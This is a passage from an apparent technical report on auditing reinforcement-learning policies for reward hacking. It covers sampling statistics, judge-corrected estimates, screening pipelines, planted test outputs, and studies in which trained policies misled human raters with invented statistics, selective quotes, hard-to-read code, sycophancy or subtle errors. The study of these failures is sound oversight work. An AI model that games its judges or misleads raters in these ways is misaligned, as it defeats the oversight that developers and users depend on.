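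Kaur warns that this is an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own exploit rate. For the same example, that model gives a limit of 3.4%, which is lower than the approximation's limit but still more than three times the limit for independent outputs.

| Clean audit of 300 outputs | Approximate 95% limit | Per million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One output per prompt, raters catch every exploit | 1% | 10,000 |
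| One output per prompt, raters catch half | 2% | 20,000 |
| Ten outputs per prompt, raters catch every exploit | 5.5% | 55,000 |
| Ten outputs per prompt, raters catch half | 11% | 110,000 |

Strong clustering occurs in real training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write code, rewarding them for passing about three tests per task. These tests are a fixed program, so they accept the same wrong solution every time. Models from one family earned reward for 2,821 solutions that failed a stricter set of tests. An audit using rules that people had decided on found that 47.6% of these solutions were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests.

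If the 2,821 solutions were independent, the 95% interval around that figure would be about 46% to 49%. Zhang instead resampled whole tasks, keeping all the solutions to a task together, and obtained an interval of 36% to 61%, about as wide as one would expect from 66 independent solutions.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found similar clustering in safety tests with three samples per prompt. In 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, none of the three samples failed, while several prompts produced failures in all three.

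Reports of an audit should state whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response (0.3% to 3.1%) but not the share of responses that were harmful.

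For a fixed number of ratings, one output from each of 300 prompts gives the tightest limit. After raters find an exploit, extra outputs per prompt can still show whether the policy produces it every time.

### Exploits that a random sample misses

A clean audit bounds the average exploit rate across the outputs the developer sampled from, but the rate in a small subset of them can be far higher. Suppose the policy exploits the judge in every answer to 0.2% of prompts and nowhere else. An audit of one answer to each of 300 random prompts has a 55% chance of missing the exploit.

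Ordinary errors by language models can be just as concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three models on thousands of variants of school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For other models and problems, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of the failures. An exploit that depends on some detail of the prompt would be equally hard to find.

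Long tasks create a similar gap. If they make up 5% of prompts, a random sample of 300 contains about 15. Even if all 15 are clean, the upper limit on the hacking rate for long tasks is 18%. Leaving out long outputs because they take longer to check would be risky. In research on coding agents cited by Zhang, the "verification gap" widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

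The policy may also behave differently under conditions that the audit never creates. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what graders reward, then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. One late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% when they claimed that it rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested only the second copy would have greatly underestimated how often the first would break its promise.

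An early checkpoint in the same run showed a much smaller difference, 40% versus 24%, so a result for one checkpoint may not hold for a later one. Exploitation doesn't always grow during training. In Zhang's experiments, the share of rewarded solutions that failed the stricter tests stayed flat over 400 steps in two model families and declined in a third. The developer has to audit the later checkpoint to find out whether exploitation has grown, stayed flat or declined.

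Audit prompts may also differ from those the released model will receive. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By a standard measure of text similarity, prompts within the collections were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Finding no reward hacking on one kind of prompt doesn't limit how often it could occur on another, unless there is reason to expect the policy to behave similarly on both.

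More queries also give rare failures more chances to appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability they observed grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Auditors could use the same idea for an exploit they already know how to recognise.

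### Sampling where exploits are likely

The same number of ratings can rule out a lower rate of exploits if the developer knows which outputs are most likely to contain them. The judge's scores are an obvious guide because an exploit has to earn reward. If raters find no exploits in 300 random outputs from the top-scoring tenth, the upper limit on exploits in that group is 1% of the group, or 0.1% of all outputs. A simple random sample would need about 3,000 ratings to reach a 0.1% limit for the whole collection. Errors in top-scoring outputs also do the most damage in training.

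However, this limit covers only exploits in the top tenth. Suppose raters examine 200 outputs from the top tenth and 100 from the rest, and find no exploits. The limit on the overall exploit rate is then about 2.7%, because any exploits might all be in the lightly sampled nine-tenths. A simple random sample of 300 with no exploits would have given a limit of 1%. Oversampling helps the developer find exploits where they expect them, but it raises the limit on the overall rate.

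The top tenth of answers by score may also be the wrong group to audit. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt, so a middling score on a hard prompt can earn a large advantage. Auditing the highest-scoring answers to each prompt would catch exploits that a single cut-off for all prompts would miss.

To combine the groups into one estimate, the developer must weight each group's result by its share of all outputs, as in any stratified sample. This requires knowing those shares and sampling from every group.

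Kim and colleagues began with random variants of a problem, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and made those more likely in the next round. After several rounds, they estimated the ordinary failure rate by giving less weight to failures from variants they had oversampled more. They kept some random sampling throughout so that no single failure had too much weight. In the best case, this method gave the same precision with 156 times fewer model answers, but in another case the improvement was only about fourfold.

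Adaptive sampling needs some failures to start from. When a round contained none, the sampling did not change, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. They also had an answer key, so checking thousands of answers took little effort. In a human audit, adaptive sampling is more useful for measuring an exploit that raters have already found than for discovering the first one.

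### Combining human ratings with the judge's scores

The judge has usually scored far more outputs than people can rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to use both sets of ratings to estimate average quality. The developer takes the judge's average over many outputs and corrects it by the average difference between people and judge on the audited ones:

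estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on audited outputs

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of 10,000 outputs. People rate a random 200 of them and find that the judge wrongly accepted 20 and made no other errors. The average correction is −20 ÷ 200, or −10 percentage points, so the estimated share of good outputs is 85%. The estimate is unbiased even though the judge accepts too many outputs, because the audit measures the judge's bias on a random sample.

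The width of the 95% interval depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors ÷ number of audited outputs)

The error is 1 for a tenth of the audited outputs and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and the margin is ±0.042. If the developer used only the human ratings, the variance would be 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, and the margin ±0.049. Matching the combined estimate's margin would then take about 280 human ratings, about 80 more than with the judge.

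A more accurate judge would save far more. In each row of this table, people find 170 good outputs and 30 bad ones, and the corrected estimate is 0.85.

| What the judge accepts among the 200 audited outputs | Margin | Human ratings needed without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 good outputs and 3 bad ones | ±0.018 | 1,490 |
| All 170 good outputs and 20 bad ones | ±0.042 | 280 |
| All 200 outputs | ±0.049 | 200 |
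| 150 good outputs and all 30 bad ones | ±0.069 | 100 |

The judge's verdicts save fewer human ratings as the policy learns to exploit the judge, which is when the audit matters most. The judge accepts more of the bad outputs, so its verdicts contain less information about which outputs are good. A judge that accepts everything saves no ratings, and one that accepts bad outputs more often than good ones makes the estimate less precise than human ratings alone would.

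*PPI++* (2023) prevents the loss in the last row by giving the judge's ratings an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 produces the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. Choosing the best weight brings the margin in the last row back to about ±0.049, but it cannot add information that the judge's verdicts lack. Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, under any correction, a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the need for human labels by at most half.

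Another option is to estimate the judge's error rates once and use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct its average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no verdicts this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. A more serious problem in an audit for reward hacking is that developers are tempted to reuse old error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured one judge on two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's accuracy score, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, sharing error rates between models made the less accurate model appear clearly better.

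Training a policy against a judge is likely to change the judge's error rates. Correcting the judge's scores with error rates measured on the starting policy's outputs would then make the trained policy look too good, so the correction needs human ratings of outputs from the checkpoint being audited.

Prediction-powered inference also works badly for very rare exploits. If people and the judge agree on all 200 audited outputs, the average correction and its estimated variance are both 0, so the usual formula gives a misleadingly narrow interval. The developer should instead use the clean-audit limit, which still allows the judge to be wrong on up to 1.5% of outputs.

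### Screening with models before people read

A developer can search tens of thousands of outputs for rare exploits by having a cheap model flag suspicious ones, a stronger model re-examine those, and people read what remains. Højmark and colleagues screened their experiments this way, looking in the models' written reasoning for signs that the models had identified the invented information as fake. The procedure for finding exploits would be the same.

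Weak graders scored each sample from 0 to 4, and GPT-5.4 regraded everything above 0. People then read the highest-scoring samples in full. For the others, they read the passages GPT-5.4 had quoted and the surrounding paragraphs.

| Models | Samples | Left after weak graders | Left after GPT-5.4 | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to cheat on tests | about 26,000 | 241 | 19 | 1 |
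| Trained to please a chosen authority | about 33,000 | 1,188 | 40 | 0 |
| Checkpoints of o3 | about 21,000 | 35 | 4 | 0 |

People had to look at only 63 of about 80,000 samples, and they rejected 62 of those. GPT-5.4 therefore raised many false alarms, but they took little time to read. Missed cases are more serious because nobody reads a sample that the weak graders have cleared. Højmark and colleagues did not check whether GPT-5.4 missed any, and they note that the scan could detect only doubts that the models wrote down.

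One confirmed case in 26,000 is a rate of 0.004% only if the screening missed nothing. The share of real cases that are confirmed is the product of the shares caught at each stage. If the weak graders catch 80% of cases, and the stronger grader and then the human reviewers each catch 90% of the cases passed to them, about 65% of real cases are confirmed. This product replaces s in the audit formula. With one confirmed case, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.02% if the screening caught everything, and 0.2% if it caught a tenth of cases. The limit can't be calculated without knowing how much the screening catches.

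To estimate how many cases the weak graders missed, people can read a random selection of the samples those graders cleared, which number about 25,760 in the first row of the table. If people read 300 of these and found nothing, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases would again be 1%, which allows for more than 250 missed cases in addition to the one people confirmed. Screening makes examples easier to find, but showing that few remain takes as much human reading as before.

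Planting known exploits among the outputs gives a quicker estimate of how well the screening catches exploits, at least those of the same type. Using the training judge as the first screen would let reward hacking through, because the policy has learned to produce outputs that satisfy that judge.

### When raters share the judge's blind spot

The sensitivity s is an average over different kinds of exploit. Raters might catch 90% of self-praising answers but no subtle medical errors. Planting only self-praising answers in the audit would then give an s of 0.9, even though s for the medical errors is 0. The limit, 3/(n × s), has no finite value when s is 0. If lay raters and the judge both accept a harmful neck exercise because the explanation sounds expert, the audit will miss it whether the raters check 300 outputs or 300,000.

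Kaur makes the same point in terms of evidence. A result can change the odds between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one of them. Raters who never recognise an exploit will report a clean audit whether or not the policy uses it, so their report does not change the odds.

Adding raters who miss the same problems doesn't help either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined panels of language models that vote on answers. Estimates of a panel's accuracy that treated the judges' errors as independent were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation between errors reduced the discrepancy to less than 1 point. Human raters with the same training and the same few minutes per answer may also make the same mistakes.

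*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports a check of an automated code reviewer in which a second model re-examined 40 verdicts and agreed with every one. By the clean-audit formula, the two would disagree on at most 7% of similar cases, but this result does not limit how often both are wrong.

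## When the human raters are misled too

A human audit can detect reward hacking only if people recognise the bad outputs that the judge accepts. Sometimes they don't, because the features that fool the judge also fool them. Many judges are trained on human preferences, so a policy that learns to exploit such a judge may also learn to mislead raters.

### Weaknesses that judges share with people

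Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain how human raters could be misled too. People with limited time take shortcuts, and earlier research found that they often approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. If a policy learns to write more assertively because its reward model shares that weakness, human approval may rise with the reward even though the answers are no more correct.

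Judges and people share only some biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while changing as little else as possible. Then they compared the choices of reward models with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting. People and reward models chose the more flattering answer at similar rates, about half of the time, while prompted judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

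An audit would therefore be more likely to expose a policy that had learned to write vaguely than one that had learned to put everything in lists. The reward models' training data helps explain the shared preference for lists. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. But the study tested rewritten answers, and no policy had been trained to exploit these features. Optimisation may find more persuasive combinations of features than a researcher would think to test.

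### How training affected the raters' accuracy

Wen and colleagues trained policies on two tasks with known correct answers and measured how well people could judge the outputs before and after training. In the reading task, each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the policy wrote a program, and a set of tests (34 on average) determined whether it was correct.

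The researchers did three training runs, two for reading and one for programming. One reading run used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In the programming run, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

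Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated outputs for the reading task. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each dataset, hid which policy had written each output, and never showed a rater the same question twice. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

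| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rater sensitivity | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

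Human approval rose in every run, but correctness barely changed. The raters' false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they approved, rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points for reading and by 18.3 points for programming. Rater sensitivity is 100% minus that rate. The sensitivity figures are probably too high because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. They also cover all wrong outputs, including ordinary mistakes that aren't exploits.

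A fall in sensitivity can look like an improvement in the policy. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong both before and after training, and raters approve all the correct ones. With the sensitivities in the first column, approval would rise from about 71% to 83%. An audit that compared this increase with the gain in judge reward would count 12 points of that gain as real improvement.

In each run, between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors on the trained policy's outputs, so the drop in accuracy did not come from a few gullible people. Less effort does not explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the policy was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. They also became more confident in their mistakes, more often approving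 wrong answers on the reading task with 100% confidence.

The raters' written comments show what persuaded them. Before training, the reading policy often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it invented statistics that sounded authoritative, quoted passages selectively and argued consistently for the wrong answer. The trained programming policy wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied more on running tests. One rater was certain that a program was correct after it passed all four tests the rater had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

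As a control, the researchers trained policies with actual correctness as the reward and had people rate a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less than under the imperfect reward. The reading policy's explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often answered "unsure". So the imperfect reward seems to have made the wrong answers persuasive, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

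### Flaws in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems when they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually could not find the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not recognise the right answer and could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. In the rerun, the trained policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

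The critics then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after. In the original study, accuracy after training was about 50%.

Another run kept the new model and instructions but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model that was given no passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains why the policy learned so little about the task. However, accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original setup, so the new model or instructions must also have mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The critics also count only falling accuracy as hacking, while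 Wang, Hao and colleagues' definition includes a reward that rises while quality stalls.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three training runs and did not repeat the human study. They found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, but they did not retrain the programming policy to check.

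The version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they made the reward flawed on purpose, to represent evaluators who don't have time to check a long article. They also say that they never prompted the policy to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that many developers without the largest computing budgets shorten texts in this way. The critics object that the paper does not mention these choices. They add that the judges in the earlier research the paper followed had help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the text.

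The human results still hold despite the critique, because the raters had the passage and the flaws in the code affect how the policy came to write misleading answers, not whether people approved them. The study is therefore good evidence that optimising against a judge that cannot check the facts can produce outputs that mislead careful people who are short of time, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training does this or how large the effect is. Developers can at least check whether their own judge is given everything it needs to verify an answer. A judge that grades research summaries without the sources is in much the same position as this reward model.

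### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

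Offline tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the experts' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this decision "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

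OpenAI judges user tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to earn. High approval in this test was therefore weak evidence that the model had improved. The experts' comments were vague, but the experts knew how the model was supposed to behave, and their approval was not part of the reward.

OpenAI gives no figures for any of these tests and calls its account of the cause an early assessment, so we can't tell from this episode how much the new reward contributed. The episode still shows why a pass rule should cover cases where experts object to a checkpoint that other raters like. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good.

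### Answers that become harder to check

Raters can also become less accurate when there is no faulty judge to exploit. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) describes a model trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded only for correct final answers, which a program checked. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a developer most needs accurate ratings.

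To make the solutions easier to check, the researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process for several rounds.

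The main human study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and by the end they judged them as well as they had judged the model's solutions before training. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids most of this loss in accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. The rewritten solutions were correct on 56.9% of test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for a version of the 2024 method. But nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

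The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over time. In one late example, it calculated that covering 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon would take 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875. It then rounded up to four gallons and did the rest of the calculation correctly. In a pilot study, ten raters caught fewer of the sneaky solutions from later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be unreliable because the raters saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or better practised.

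### More time, sources and tools

Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to read what they could of a passage and assess the argument, but the passages would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Giving raters more time is the obvious remedy, but the researchers did not vary the time limit or the raters' expertise, so we cannot tell from their study how much sensitivity extra time would restore.

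Giving human raters plenty of time does not make up for gaps in their knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each code review task but still missed many bugs that models found, partly because some did not know enough about the subject of the code.

Access to sources helps only if raters use them to test the answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people assess long answers from GPT-4 and research the claims online. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Some also received research guidance written by GPT-4, but this gave no overall advantage. A rater who starts with the model's answer may mainly look for support for it. This is another reason for raters to write down what a good answer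 needs before they read the policy's answer.

Tools can do the checks that people do badly. Wen and colleagues' raters could run programs but wrote only a few tests, and the trained policy's wrong programs often passed them. Running a large set of tests held out from training would have exposed these programs. For answers based on documents, software can mark the quotations that match the source word for word. This would catch invented quotations but not selective ones.

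### Critiques and opposing arguments

A model can also help raters by pointing out possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* tested this with bugs people had deliberately inserted into code. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught many more bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were typical of the contractors who worked on ChatGPT and, according to the paper, do not represent the best human performance.

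A critique is useful only if the rater checks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used models as judges and found that a single independent critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate. The critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge verified the critic's claims. In the model pairings that did not benefit, judges checked far less once they had a critique. Human raters may do the same, so their instructions should ask them to confirm each alleged fault themselves.

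Another option is to show raters arguments for both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on questions about unfamiliar technologies. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the correct statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A rater who reads only the policy's argument is in a similar position to the participants who read only one side.

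More than 40% of individual judgements were still wrong after debate. Combining and weighting several people's votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 with help from a debate were right 70.1% of the time.

Opposing arguments may be most useful when the policy is wrong. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Reading arguments for both answers first did not improve people's overall accuracy, but it did improve their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. That could be a good trade-off for an audit, whose main purpose is to find bad outputs. However, raters who see a case against every answer might also reject more good ones, so the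 developer should measure their false alarms.

### Planting outputs known to be bad

Whatever help the raters receive, the developer can measure their sensitivity, the share of bad outputs they reject, by mixing outputs already known to be bad into the audit. If raters reject 14 of 40 planted outputs, their estimated sensitivity is 35%. When the audit finds no other bad outputs, correcting for that sensitivity nearly triples the upper limit on the rate of bad outputs. The audit also needs outputs known to be good, because otherwise a rater who rejected everything would appear ideal.

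The planted outputs have to be as convincing as the trained policy's mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' first reading run, raters caught 59% of the starting policy's wrong answers but only 35% of the trained policy's. A developer who planted mistakes from the starting policy would have overestimated sensitivity by 24 percentage points. Tasks with an answer key are a good source, because the developer can use the key to find wrong outputs from the audited checkpoint. Without a key, an expert can insert a specific error into a good output, or a model can write convincing wrong answers, as the sneaky prover did. Any of these may still be easier or harder to spot than a real exploit.

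Twenty planted outputs are too few to measure one rater precisely, but if five raters each judge 20 different ones, the margin of error for their average sensitivity is at most about 10 percentage points. Small tests can still remove the worst raters. Wen and colleagues tested 45 candidates for the reading task on ten practice questions each and kept 35, mainly rejecting people who agreed with the model whatever it argued. But someone guessing at random would get at least seven of ten right about 17% of the time.

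Repeating some outputs later in the audit reveals raters whose verdicts change for no good reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends these repeats and a random order, after finding that identical content in one collection had received ratings across the entire scale. Asking raters to confirm their earlier choices is a poor substitute. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and people missed 91% of the swaps. Consistent raters can still be wrong if the same argument misleads them both times.

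Experts can also estimate sensitivity without planted outputs by re-examining a random sample of the outputs that raters approved. Suppose raters reject 20 of 300 outputs, all correctly, and approve the other 280. An expert with no time limit examines 60 of the approved outputs, chosen at random, and finds that 6 of them (10%) are bad. The raters therefore probably missed about 28 bad outputs, which puts their sensitivity at 20 ÷ 48, or about 42%. This method uses the policy's real mistakes, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but it counts only the mistakes that the expert recognises.

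## Checking with other models, answer keys and training logs

Human raters are too slow to follow a whole training run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI checked a policy's answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps. With about 26 criteria per prompt and 19 checkpoints, one run required roughly 148,000 verdicts. At half a minute each, a person would need more than 1,200 hours. The researchers used other models instead. Developers can also use answer keys and programs that search the training logs.

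As with human raters, the value of such a reference depends on whether its errors are independent of the judge's. If they are, even a fairly inaccurate reference can expose hacking, because training doesn't select for outputs that the reference misjudges.

### A panel of stronger models

The Scale AI researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers as the judge, but its scores did not affect the reward. The panel and judge used the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap between their scores comes from how they applied the criteria.

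The main measure covers what the policy has just learned to get credit for:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the judge marks it as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. If the newly credited criteria are worth 200 points and the whole panel rejects 130 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

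| Subject | Judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In training with the weak judge, that judge's score rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points, so greater capability did not protect them.

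The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which have rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that score. These results support the panel's verdict, although the grader here was also a model, GPT-4.1.

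The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of hacking than its level, since the weak judge was already making many errors at the first checkpoint. But a rise can also mislead, because when real improvement slows, random changes in the judge's verdicts make up a larger share of the new credits. The rate can then go up while the number of wrong credits stays the same, so a developer should track both the rate and the number.

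GPT-5.4 described the judge's mistake in each of 53,447 cases where it wrongly gave credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving posture advice but not the required warning about numbness. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic instead of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Since two judges of such different quality made similar kinds of errors, the panel may share some of those weaknesses.

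### How closely the panel matches people

To check the panel, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria per subject as met or unmet. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet" verdicts and is 100 for a perfect match. For each type of verdict, F1 combines the share of the panel's verdicts that matched the experts' with the share of the experts' verdicts that the panel reproduced.

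| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Strong judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Weak judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The panel agrees with the experts about as well as human graders agree with each other on similar benchmarks, but so does the strong judge. The experts might therefore side with the judge in many of the cases where the panel rejects its new credits, which are 15% to 21% of those credits. The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds because the rates count only unanimous rejections, but this is true only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right.

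The experts also labelled answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies. On those ordinary answers, the weak judge was only about four to six points behind the panel, which is little indication of how heavily a policy would exploit that judge. Nobody has measured how well the panel matches experts on answers that a policy has optimised against a judge.

Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Some of that agreement may come from shared errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. The formula for effective sample size puts the correlation between those judges at about 0.44. With that correlation, a panel of three would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent votes.

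### Comparing answers without the rubric

The panel used the same rubrics as the judge, so it could not detect problems the rubrics left out. The researchers therefore had the same three models compare answers from the trained and untrained medical policies, with and without the rubric. The models chose the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

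About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults. The policy learned to write answers nearly three times as long, containing more claims overall and more false claims.

The reversal may be partly due to the instructions for the comparison without a rubric, which were to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but no people rated these pairs, so we don't know whether physicians would have preferred the untrained policy as often. The same three models gave opposite results under different instructions, which shows that independence depends on the instructions as well as the model.

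### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

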